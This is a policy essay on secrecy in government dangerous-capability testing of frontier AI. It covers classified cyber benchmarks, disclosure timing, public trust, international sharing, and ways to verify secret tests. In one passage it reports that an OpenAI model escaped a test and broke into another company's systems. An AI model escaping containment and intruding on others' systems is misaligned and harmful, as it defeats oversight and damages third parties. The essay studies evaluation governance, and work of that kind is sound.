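Two invented evaluations illustrate these arguments. In the biological one, a model answers 150 questions about problems a novice might have when trying to grow a dangerous virus. In the cyber one, a model attacks a copy of a power company's network ten times. The copy includes a real VPN gateway with a flaw its maker doesn't yet know about. "Restricted" means the evaluator shares the material in confidence without requiring security clearances.

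| Part | Virus test | Network test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Public in outline, so readers can see who the attacker is; intelligence on real groups is classified | Public in outline, so companies know what to prepare for; intelligence on foreign hackers is classified |
| Method | Public, because the number of attempts and the marking rules teach nobody biology | Mostly public; techniques from a state's own hackers are classified, because targets could learn to block them |
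| Test items | Restricted with no end date, because the answers could help an attacker for decades; classified if they come from secret research | Restricted until customers have repaired the gateway, then public |
| Threshold | Public, because a score of 60% doesn't help anyone grow a virus | Public, because "three successes in ten attempts" doesn't reveal the flaw |
| Result | Total is public; scores for each step are restricted, because they show where the model helps most | Total is public at the model's release; full logs are restricted, because they record a working attack |
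| Decision | Public, unless it reveals a gap in the safeguards that the developer hasn't closed | Public advice to update software; names of companies that are still vulnerable are restricted |

Only material that comes from state secrets is classified here. Many of the people who could improve the virus test, such as foreign vaccine researchers and the developer's own biologists, have no American or British clearance, but they could see restricted questions after signing an agreement. Restricted questions are less well protected than classified ones, because breaking such an agreement usually carries a lighter penalty than leaking a state secret, and a company's computers may be easier to break into. An official could reasonably classify a few of the most dangerous questions for that reason.

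### Software flaws and weapon recipes

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a product usually tells its maker privately, waits for a fix, and then publishes the details. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar system for dangerous abilities in AI models. A developer or outside researcher who finds such an ability would report it to a government coordinator, who would pass important reports to defenders, such as the agencies and companies that can act on them. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public finds out.

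In O'Brien and colleagues' cyber example, a developer finds before release that its model is good at attacking networks and works with the government to use that skill to protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something like this in 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, through Project Glasswing. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, those organisations controlled much of America's critical infrastructure.

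In the invented network test, the evaluator might report the flaw to the gateway's maker on 1 March. The maker could release a repair on 1 April, and most customers might install it by June. The evaluator could then publish the test item and the model's full log, which would help other testers and do little harm. No date is perfectly safe, because some customers never install repairs. A repair also doesn't stop the model from finding another flaw, which is a reason to publish the model's overall score early, before the details of a particular attack.

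If the virus test shows on 1 March that a model can explain a better way to grow a dangerous virus, no software update can protect people from that virus, and a vaccine may take years or never arrive. In O'Brien and colleagues' biological example, an improvement to a free design tool makes it much better at designing pathogens, and governments monitor the danger and develop countermeasures gradually. The coordinator is still useful, but the evaluator may never be able to publish the details.

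Some weaknesses in biological security can be repaired. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for dangerous sequences. If a test showed that a model could help a customer get past those checks, the companies could improve them, and the evaluator could describe the problem once they had. But the repair may be slow. According to CSIS, an update to the US framework for these checks was due in August 2025 and was still unfinished a year later.

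Nuclear designs stay dangerous for even longer, because the physics doesn't change. The Energy Department has to review its guides to Restricted Data at least every five years and declassify anything that no longer meets the criteria. Evaluators could review their hidden biological questions in the same way, but they would have to check whether each question was still dangerous as well as whether it was still useful, because a question might become useless as a test once every new model could answer it, yet be no safer to publish.

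## What does secret testing cost in public trust?

When an agency keeps part of a dangerous-capability test secret, outsiders have less evidence for judging the result. They can still check that the agency's conclusion follows if it publishes the method, the threshold and the total score, but if it publishes only a verdict, they have to decide how much to trust the officials who issued it.

### The weight of a pass

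Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sound test passes 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. A safe model is then 9.5 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, and this ratio measures how strongly a pass counts as evidence of safety. Someone who thought a model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test should, after a pass, put the chance that it is unsafe at about 10%.

Suppose also that, with probability c, officials issue a pass whatever the test shows, perhaps because the company has friends in government. The weight of a pass becomes:

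(c + (1 − c) × 0.95) ÷ (c + (1 − c) × 0.10)

| c | Weight of a pass | Chance that a model with a pass is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 6.6 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 36% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% |

Even slight interference does a lot of damage, because a sound test passes few unsafe models. At c = 0.2, 28% of unsafe models pass, most of them automatically.

Outsiders who see only the verdict have to guess how often the agency interferes. If an agency never interferes but the public thinks it does so a fifth of the time, its passing verdicts persuade people no more than those of an agency that really does interfere that often.

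Incompetence can reduce the weight of a pass as much as dishonesty can. A test run with poor tools might pass half of all unsafe models. Even if nobody interfered, a pass would then have a weight of only 1.9, about the same as a pass from a good test that officials override half the time.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes both complaints about the American arrangement. It says outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators are any good, and may suspect cronyism when the government approves or refuses a model. In the example, an unsafe model is 18 times as likely as a safe one to fail the sound test. If officials also failed one model in five regardless of its test result, an unsafe model would be only about 3.8 times as likely to fail.

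The government doesn't publish the test results, so the American public doesn't even get a verdict. When a covered model goes on sale, customers can't tell what the testers found or whether the developer changed anything.

After officials forced two Anthropic models offline in June, people could reasonably take a model's release as a sign that the government had found it acceptable, even if the administration never meant to reassure the public. The White House denied that it was overseeing all new models, and the order is mainly supposed to give defenders an early look at powerful hacking tools, which could help them even if nobody else trusted the test.

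Most of the critics accept some secrecy. In a letter, 28 groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology acknowledge that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework. The signatories range from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group. Cato would withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but would publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it, including the classified threshold.

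### One agency sets the standard and judges against it

Under the order, the NSA helps write the classified benchmark, and its director makes the final decision on which models are covered. In a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside can catch the agency's mistakes. It could label a harmless model as covered, which would delay the developer and waste officials' time, or miss a dangerous one, which would then reach the public without the safeguards it needed.

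Liu also expects the arrangement to discourage developers from joining, because they can't examine the benchmark or check that the NSA applies it equally to their competitors. Companies reportedly agreed to the framework in August, so this doesn't seem to have happened yet. But their agreement is poor evidence that they trust the benchmark, because it came so soon after the June shutdown.

The best reply is that the NSA has unusual expertise and doesn't act alone. Two other departments help write the benchmark, and the NSA's director must consult officials including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cyber-defence agency, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Even Senator Ted Budd, who wanted the civilian testing centre to publish again, called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class" in the letter his office released. It also isn't unusual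 for one agency to both write and enforce rules, as the NRC does for nuclear plants.

These replies address doubts about competence better than doubts about motive. The officials the director consults all work for the same president. They might spot a technical error, but their agreement won't reassure anyone who suspects the administration of favouring a company. Ropes & Gray points out that the criteria, unlike most federal standards, won't be open to public comment. The NSA's record on encryption standards gives outsiders reason to respect its skill and to wonder whose interests it serves.

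OpenAI had proposed a different approach on the day the president signed the order. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". CAISI would test the most capable models before release and suggest safeguards, and developers would publish the findings and explain how they had responded. The blueprint wasn't a reply to the secret framework, which didn't exist yet. It suits OpenAI in one important way, because the developer, not the government, would decide whether to release the model.

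### Who has read the rules

Critics also object that secrecy favours large companies. The coalition warns in its letter that a framework known only to the biggest developers could entrench their models and let them shape the rules to suit themselves. A conservative commentator, in the Washington Examiner's *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, accepts that the administration meant well but thinks the decision harms competition and destroys trust. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) also objects that secrecy favours established companies.

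It is unclear how exclusive the meetings were. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally left out smaller and open-source companies. But Forlini (2026) was told that "a variety of smaller companies" attended on 4 August, along with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), those at the meeting also discussed open-source models. The White House hasn't published a list of participants, so outsiders can't check how many small companies saw the text.

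Large companies also carry most of the burden. If the leaked accounts are right, the framework covers only closed, state-of-the-art models, so a small developer whose model is well behind the frontier would have no 30-day review to prepare for. A company that is catching up is in a harder position. If it expects to finish a much stronger model in March, it has to decide now whether to pay for secure storage and detailed access logs, while its larger competitors already know whether the government will ask for them.

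Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become the expected standard of care. Even a developer that never joined could then face criticism for ignoring rules it had never been allowed to read.

The objection seems strongest for the companies that want to *use* covered models early. A small water company might need one to find flaws in its network before attackers do, but it doesn't know how to qualify as a trusted partner. Liu compares this with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the federal cyber-defence agency set up in 2021 without publishing clear criteria for joining. Its first members were mostly large technology and security companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud, and the agency's advisers later told it to explain how others could join.

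OpenAI, one of the large companies that saw the framework early, wanted clear rules too. In July, its head of global affairs rejected an "undefined federal process" and asked for consistent, repeatable tests (Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). In August, OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* said the company had pushed for CAISI to have a central role, with defined criteria and timelines. OpenAI praised the administration's work both times. It did not ask the administration to publish the framework, and a company can get predictable rules without the public seeing them.

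### Political pressure on the testers

People also worry that officials could change or bury a finding for political reasons. In May, before the order, a critic interviewed for Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) feared that evaluations would become "another political tool". The Cato Institute (2026) argued in July that a government with power over releases would probably punish companies it disliked.

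*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, gives some support to these fears. By its account, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the June shutdown, but the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. This doesn't show that the decision was wrong, but publishing CAISI's findings wouldn't have explained it, because officials mostly made it on other grounds.

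The centre's informal reporting line to the White House raised the same worry in the autumn. In the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy on such powerful technology.

Closer ties to the president could help CAISI, because an independent tester is of little use if nobody listens to it. OpenAI's blueprint recommends that CAISI's director report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member, partly to give the centre more authority. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and an interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. Despite these ties, AISI publishes scores for named American models. According to Transformer, the companies' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos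 and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, although CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't mention.

Britain's example suggests that closeness to political leaders does less harm to trust when the testers keep publishing. If a minister changed a published score, the developer or another laboratory might notice. The centre in Washington had mostly stopped publishing before it moved closer to the White House, so outsiders have no recent series of reports to check for changes. The critics are describing a risk, though, and none of them has pointed to a finding that officials altered.

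### Mistakes that stay in the file

Even honest experts make mistakes, and a secret test has fewer readers to catch them. If each qualified reader had a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw, ten cleared officials would have about a 40% chance of finding it between them (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a hundred outside readers more than 99%. This assumes that readers work independently. Ten people in one agency, with the same training and software, would probably do worse than 40%.

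Developers can correct some mistakes if the agencies share their assessments, but they have a reason to look only for mistakes that hurt them. A company will complain if it learns why the NSA wrongly labeled its harmless model as covered, but it has no reason to request another review if the NSA fails to label its dangerous model as covered.

Companies may not have a reliable way to complain either. In a letter of 3 August, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), five Democratic senators asked whether a company would get notice of a decision, a chance to submit technical evidence and a right of appeal. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They requested unclassified answers within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

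Protect Democracy's lawsuit has so far done little to let outsiders look for mistakes. The government released 132 pages in September, then withheld 30 records in full in October. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, found the released pages almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, says they showed little except that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption as well as mistakes that greater transparency could prevent.

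Members of Congress made a similar argument about weapons that summer. The Pentagon's testing office had long put its annual reports online, but readers now need a Defense Department access card to open them. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publication helps make sure the military fixes serious faults before they injure or kill service members, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The history of mock attacks on nuclear plants supports their argument, since the NRC restored its tests only after the failures became public. But publication doesn't guarantee a repair. NIST kept Dual EC in its standards for six years after two researchers publicly described its flaw.

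### Access is not a result

To reassure people, the government or a company often announces that testers had access to a model. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that leading companies have promised to give outside evaluators access.

Two government teams could each have the same model for 30 days. One might run 200 tasks ten times each, with good tools and the safeguards switched off. The other might spend most of the month getting the software to work and try a dozen prompts on the last afternoon. Both could truthfully announce that they had 30 days of access before release, but the public couldn't tell from that whether the model was dangerous.

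Access produces evidence only if testers explain what they did with it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose: the system tested, the tools it could use, how the testers drew out its abilities, the resources they had, and how they checked the results.

Researchers need the same information to compare their work with the government's. Suppose a university designs its own hacking test, and a new model scores 45%. If the NSA published even a rough description of its benchmark, the university could judge whether the two tests measure the same ability. Without that description, it can't tell whether the government would find the score alarming or trivial.

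Researchers have lost only part of the shared baseline, because AISI and several companies still publish scores. The main gap is what the American government knows about American models.

But some reports on Chinese models have also become less informative. In a letter of 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models reportedly no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Under the administration's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to research both topics and publish the results "as appropriate". Publishing them seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon or break into a network. Withholding harmless results makes it harder for people to believe that the government has a good reason to withhold others.

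### Evidence that people trust secret tests less

In its letter, the coalition predicts that secrecy will probably lead to "a loss of public trust", and Cato expects greater public distrust. Both predictions are plausible, but neither document cites a survey or experiment to support them. Gold mentions polls in which the public increasingly favours guardrails for AI. People who want more guardrails might still prefer a secret test to none, so these polls aren't evidence of opposition to secret testing.

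As evidence, the senators write that shares in a Chinese AI developer on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June shutdown. But investors may have been reacting to the sudden loss of two American models or to other news about the company. The shares might have risen just as much if the government had published its reasons in full.

An experiment could test whether disclosure helps people judge safety tests or only makes them feel safer. Researchers could tell some people only that a model had passed a government test, and give others the method, threshold and score as well. They would also need to include a badly designed test. If people trusted every detailed report more, including the one on the bad test, disclosure would be reassuring them without helping them judge.

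Publishing results can also lower trust for good reason. In 2015, leaked results of covert airport tests gave American passengers a more accurate idea of how well the checkpoints worked, and so less reason to trust them.

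## What does secret testing cost in cooperation between countries?

A government that sees only the verdict of another country's secret test is in much the same position as the public, though it may be able to test the model itself. If many governments do that, developers face repeated reviews and more officials handle unreleased models. A government without the access or experts to run its own test has to trust the verdict or ignore it.

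Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's certificates without repeating the tests. This requires criteria that both countries can read and testing that both can inspect. The Common Criteria members limited general recognition to the lower assurance levels, partly because they couldn't see what a foreign laboratory had done at the higher ones. If the United States certified models with its classified cyber benchmark, a French official could read neither the criteria nor the evidence.

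Governments can't yet recognise each other's safety test results for frontier models, because none of them issues safety certificates and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science hasn't agreed on what a score means. But they will find it harder to agree if secrecy keeps them from comparing their work.

### Ten governments and twenty models

Suppose ten governments each want to know whether 20 new models a year are dangerous. With mutual recognition, one government tests each model and the other nine accept the result, so 20 evaluations are enough. Without mutual recognition, the ten governments run 200 evaluations, at roughly ten times the cost.

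The delay could matter more to developers than the money. If each review takes 30 days, the limit in the American order, ten governments reviewing a model in turn would take 300 days. By then a competitor would probably have released something better. The developer could instead submit the model to all ten at once and finish in 30 days, but they would all have access to an unreleased model. If each had a 1% chance of leaking something valuable about it, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With 20 models a year, developers could expect about two leaks a year, compared with one every five years if a single government tested each model.

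In practice the total would be well below 200, because many governments couldn't carry out 20 serious evaluations a year. Those governments would know less about the models their citizens use.

Some repetition is worthwhile. Thurnherr warns that institutes that share everything and never duplicate one another's work could end up with a research "monoculture", in which they all make the same mistake. If one test misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time, two independent tests both miss it only 4% of the time. Two governments could test each model and the other eight could rely on their results, which would take 40 evaluations. The second test adds much less if both governments use the same questions and tools, which they can't check if both tests are secret.

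### Thresholds, warnings and motives

Governments that test separately may also reach conflicting decisions. Suppose a model answers 65% of the questions correctly on a biology test that three countries use. The first country has a public danger threshold of 60%, the second has one of 70%, and the third keeps its threshold secret. The developer has to add safeguards in the first country, can sell the model unchanged in the second, and has to guess what the third requires. The two public thresholds conflict, but officials in those countries can compare their reasons and may find that they had different attackers in mind.

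Secrecy can make warnings late or vague. An intelligence agency that found a dangerous ability in a classified AI test would have to remove anything that revealed its methods before warning other countries. The edited warning might be no more useful to them than the Austrian memo on the ROCA flaw was to Estonia.

Foreign governments may also suspect that a test serves trade or military aims. The American testing centre helped to publish the report on Kimi K3 while saying little about American models, so a Chinese company could reasonably wonder whether the report was meant to improve safety or to help American companies' sales. The company can at least dispute the published scores, but it couldn't dispute secret ones. Suspicion can also lead countries to reject work that may be sound, as happened with the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers.

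### Sorting what to share

The fullest public proposal on what AI safety institutes should tell one another comes from Thurnherr, who wrote it for the British and American institutes soon after the Network began. An institute first asks whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, increase other members' capacity or help the members agree. If so, it asks whether the information is proprietary, and whether a leak could speed up a competitor's research or help someone misuse a model. The answers put the information in one of three groups:

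| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep from the Network for now |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for evaluations and for managing risk | Detailed methods, including ways to draw out dangerous abilities | Results for a model that its developer hasn't released |
| Testing software | Results for a model already on the market | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Unfinished research | Model weights and other company secrets |
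| Lessons on running an institute | Forecasts of risks and capabilities | Detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

An institute could still share some of the last group with individual allies. Thurnherr's main worry here is that developers will stop cooperating. Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model, so one careless disclosure to the Network might lead the company to withhold its next model.

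The release date matters a lot under this scheme. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI launched it. If AISI had followed the scheme strictly, Singapore's institute would have had to wait at least until the launch to learn that the model could break into a well-defended network. The delay would protect OpenAI's business, but it would give Singapore's hospitals and banks less time to prepare than those of any ally AISI told earlier.

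The categories are broad, as Thurnherr acknowledges. "Results" covers both a score for chemistry homework and a score for nerve agents, which a government would want to treat differently. The proposal also dates from when the two institutes were expected to hold the most important information. In the United States, the NSA now runs the classified cyber benchmark, so the civilian centre may never receive results from it to share.

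### Allies with access to one another's secrets

Some governments can exchange classified results. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intelligence for decades through the Five Eyes partnership. All except New Zealand also belong to the Network. Only six of the 45 possible pairs among the Network's ten members consist of two Five Eyes countries.

Other countries aren't completely shut out. The United States has agreements with the European Union, France, Japan and South Korea, among others, to protect the classified information they exchange. These agreements govern how to handle secrets but don't oblige anyone to share them. A country that receives a secret normally needs the owner's permission to pass it on.

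Suppose an American test shows that a new model can break into a popular make of VPN gateway, and the NSA tells its British counterpart. British officials can quietly warn the companies that use the gateway in Britain. They can't tell their French colleagues in the Network without American permission, even if French hospitals use the same equipment. At the next Network meeting, some people may know that a published score badly understates what the model can do but not be allowed to tell the others.

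It isn't publicly known whether the Five Eyes have exchanged results from classified AI tests. If they have, that is better than each working alone, and a small group is less likely to leak than a large one. But the arrangement divides the Network, because some members may have information they don't share and the others can't tell what they are missing.

Access to the models may follow similar lines. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) describes a debate among the G7, a group of large advanced economies, over a "trusted partner" framework for American models. Meanwhile, China was offering free AI and training to developing countries, which the G7 hadn't consulted. A government that can get neither an American model nor the American test results has an obvious reason to consider China's offer.

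### Chinese and Indian product tests

Governments that can't or won't rely on foreign certificates can require their own, as China did for computer security. China doesn't belong to the Common Criteria arrangement, although it adopted the criteria as a national standard. In 2008 it announced that 13 kinds of security product would need a Chinese certificate. After the United States, the EU and Japan objected, China delayed the rule until 2010 and limited it to government purchases. Since 2017, its Cybersecurity Law has required companies to have critical network equipment and specialised security products certified or tested by a qualified body before selling them to any buyer.

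So two countries can use nearly the same criteria and still test everything twice. A foreign maker may have to explain its design to a Chinese laboratory after explaining it to a German one, and the maker's government may worry about what the Chinese laboratory learns.

India is a more awkward case because it belongs to the Common Criteria arrangement and has issued internationally recognised certificates since 2013, yet still requires telecoms equipment to be tested under Indian rules. In April 2025 it introduced security tests for surveillance cameras, and manufacturers may have to let government-approved laboratories examine their source code. Officials were worried about spying, particularly through Chinese cameras. A foreign certificate gives little assurance against this if the laboratory didn't check for hidden connections to China.

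Rules like these can protect local companies as well as national security, and more openness about foreign tests wouldn't remove the motive to protect local companies. But secrecy gives governments a respectable argument for such rules. If a country can't see how the United States tested a model, it can insist on its own test before the model goes on sale, and might ask for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, much as India asks for source code. A developer could give up a small market rather than comply, but would find it much harder to give up India.

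### Rivals

Among allies, secrecy mostly wastes money and time. Between rivals it could do more damage, or it could be the only sensible policy.

Suppose the United States and China would each agree not to use a model that can shut down power grids, as long as the other did the same. Each would want evidence that the other was keeping its word. If all the relevant tests are secret, neither can tell whether the other is cheating. Cautious officials on each side will assume that it is, so on this view secrecy rules out restraint even when both governments want it.

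The opposite view is that the evidence would be too useful to an enemy to share. A realistic American test might copy the network of an American power company, and its logs would show which defences failed. Giving Chinese officials those logs to reassure them would also show them where to attack. A high score could also frighten them into speeding up their own AI work.

The second argument is strong for test items and logs but weak for general methods, which would reveal nothing to China about a particular power company. Total scores are harder to judge because the same score can both reassure and alarm.

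The first argument relies too heavily on publication. A government that was cheating would publish a low score or test the wrong model, so its rival would still need a way to check. For models already on the market, each side can often run its own tests, as British and American testers did with Kimi K3 and a Shanghai laboratory did with foreign models. But the models that matter most for restraint are those that companies or armies keep private. Neither side can test the other's private models, so it would have to trust whatever scores the other published.

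Commentators who want the US and China to talk disagree about how much to attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices on subjects such as cyberattacks and weapons, with no negotiated deal and no discussion of export controls or access to American models. They also want technical experts in both delegations, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back* proposes the much bigger step of requiring an American safety certificate for every model, including Chinese models that anyone can download. Websites that host models would have to check for the certificate, and China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one.

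The modest version seems more realistic. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to accept an American certificate whose criteria it couldn't read, and the United States has just classified its most important criteria. The two countries could start exchanging methods without first solving that problem. Unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University have gone on since 2019, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes their survival to mutual interest, "not mutual trust".

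### Washington and Beijing in 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May, the American and Chinese leaders agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Less than a month later, however, the American order set up the classified benchmark and the system of trusted partners.

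China recruited its own partners over the summer. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) counts 29 signatories to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Very few of the countries that help write the Network's guides, or of the new organisation's members, would have reason to accept the other group's tests unless somebody makes the two sets comparable.

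In September the leaders met again in Washington and agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). The obstacles include fierce competition and accusations of AI theft (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators suspected that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead, and they expected tighter technology controls to follow. More open testing would probably not have changed their minds, since their complaint was about the whole rivalry.

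The most relevant statement came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would cover methods, not test results, and the alert channel wouldn't carry ordinary results either because it is for serious incidents. EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

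A shared definition of a serious incident could matter quite soon. If a model escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July, American officials might call it a serious incident while Chinese officials treated a similar case as a company's private embarrassment. One side would then not use the channel when the other most expected a call. The two countries could agree on a definition without showing each other any tests, and Thurnherr lists such definitions among the things to share by default.

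On 19 November, at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither country could verify this agreement by testing the other's models, because compliance depends on how armies use them.

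### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closest to a promise to share results. It came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Its signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository, which could include benchmarking tools and stress-test results. They also want the Network to help make results comparable between countries.

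The declaration doesn't define "non-sensitive", so Britain could sign and go on withholding its biological results as long as it considered them sensitive. The commitment is voluntary, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it sets no shared limits on risk. Still, a common format would be useful. If two institutes both had to report the number of attempts, the tools and the state of the safeguards, readers could at least see when their scores weren't comparable.

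The list of signatories changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, and says the declaration remains open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The Dutch version also adds "verification" to the subjects that need urgent results.

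Neither the United States nor China signed, although Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the Network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan appear on the Dutch list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so the repository could still contain findings on some of the strongest American models, but the US government would not have to add anything.

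### The United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has argued for common tests more directly than any of these agreements. In a speech in Geneva in July, he said that when countries agree on how to test systems and measure risk, "safety travels with the technology", and that incompatible rules raise costs and protect no one.

On 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework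 within a year* (2026). The next day he repeated the call for common methods at the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

None of this obliges a government to hand over a test result. It is a request for a framework that doesn't exist yet, and governments could use common methods while keeping their scores secret. Openness about near misses would require more of them, because an intelligence agency would prefer not to mention a near miss during a classified test.

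Guterres also told the Council that the UN's new scientific panel on AI gives all countries the same evidence to work from (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). But the panel can share only the evidence it is allowed to see. If the most worrying test results stay in Washington, Beijing and a few allied capitals, those governments will enter negotiations knowing more than the panel does.

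## How can outsiders check a test they are not allowed to see?

The UN's scientific panel will probably never read the NSA's test questions, and neither will most voters, companies or foreign ministries. They could still get some evidence about whether a secret test was fair. Suppose an agency announces that a new model scored 52% on 200 secret biology questions, below its danger threshold of 60%. An outsider might doubt several things:

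- whether the questions measure anything dangerous;
- whether the agency marked the answers correctly;
- whether officials moved the threshold after seeing the score;
- whether they tested the model that customers actually use;
- whether the announcement is true.

Researchers and officials have proposed or tried seven kinds of arrangement that settle some of these doubts. None settles all of them.

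### A public method with secret questions

In the simplest arrangement, the agency publishes how it tests and what score counts as dangerous, and hides only the questions and answers. NIST's programme with hidden datasets is similar, but it has no danger threshold. Its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026).

Outsiders can then see that 52% is below 60% and that every company faces the same threshold. They can also write their own version of the test. If a university used the published method to write 200 new questions and got a score of 55%, the three-point difference could easily be luck. A score of 75% would be hard to explain by luck, because chance rarely produces a gap of more than about ten points between two tests of this size. The university would then have good reason to ask which test was wrong.

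Outsiders still can't tell whether the secret questions fit the published description. For example, FedScoop reports that PhD-level evaluators reviewed DualChem's chemistry questions, but readers have to trust that the reviewers checked them properly.

An agency can make its private test more believable by running a public one next to it, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. The public test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. According to NIST, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the private test, the models attacked a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. Both tests ranked the models in the same order, so someone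 who repeats only the public test has some reason to believe the private result.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) suggests keeping the American benchmarks classified but publishing a simpler screen based on computing power or capability. Developers would then know in advance whether the government was likely to want a closer look.

### Details for officials and a summary for everyone else

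Some results are too sensitive to publish even as a score for each step. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies give government institutes their full methods and results in confidence. The institutes would then write summaries telling the public at least whether a model had crossed a particular danger threshold.

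Bowen and colleagues also want companies to test each model both with and without its safeguards, and one of their experiments shows why. Two OpenAI models from 2024, o1 and GPT-4o, each got 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions right, so both would have crossed a danger threshold of 60%. But when the researchers asked 39 more openly dangerous questions, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with only 10–15%. Someone who knew only that both models had crossed the threshold wouldn't have known about this difference. The sample was small and both models are now obsolete, but reporting only that a model crossed the threshold would hide the same difference between newer ones.

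A summary can be too vague to use. Meta wrote of its Llama 3.1 model that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Bowen and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without its safeguards.

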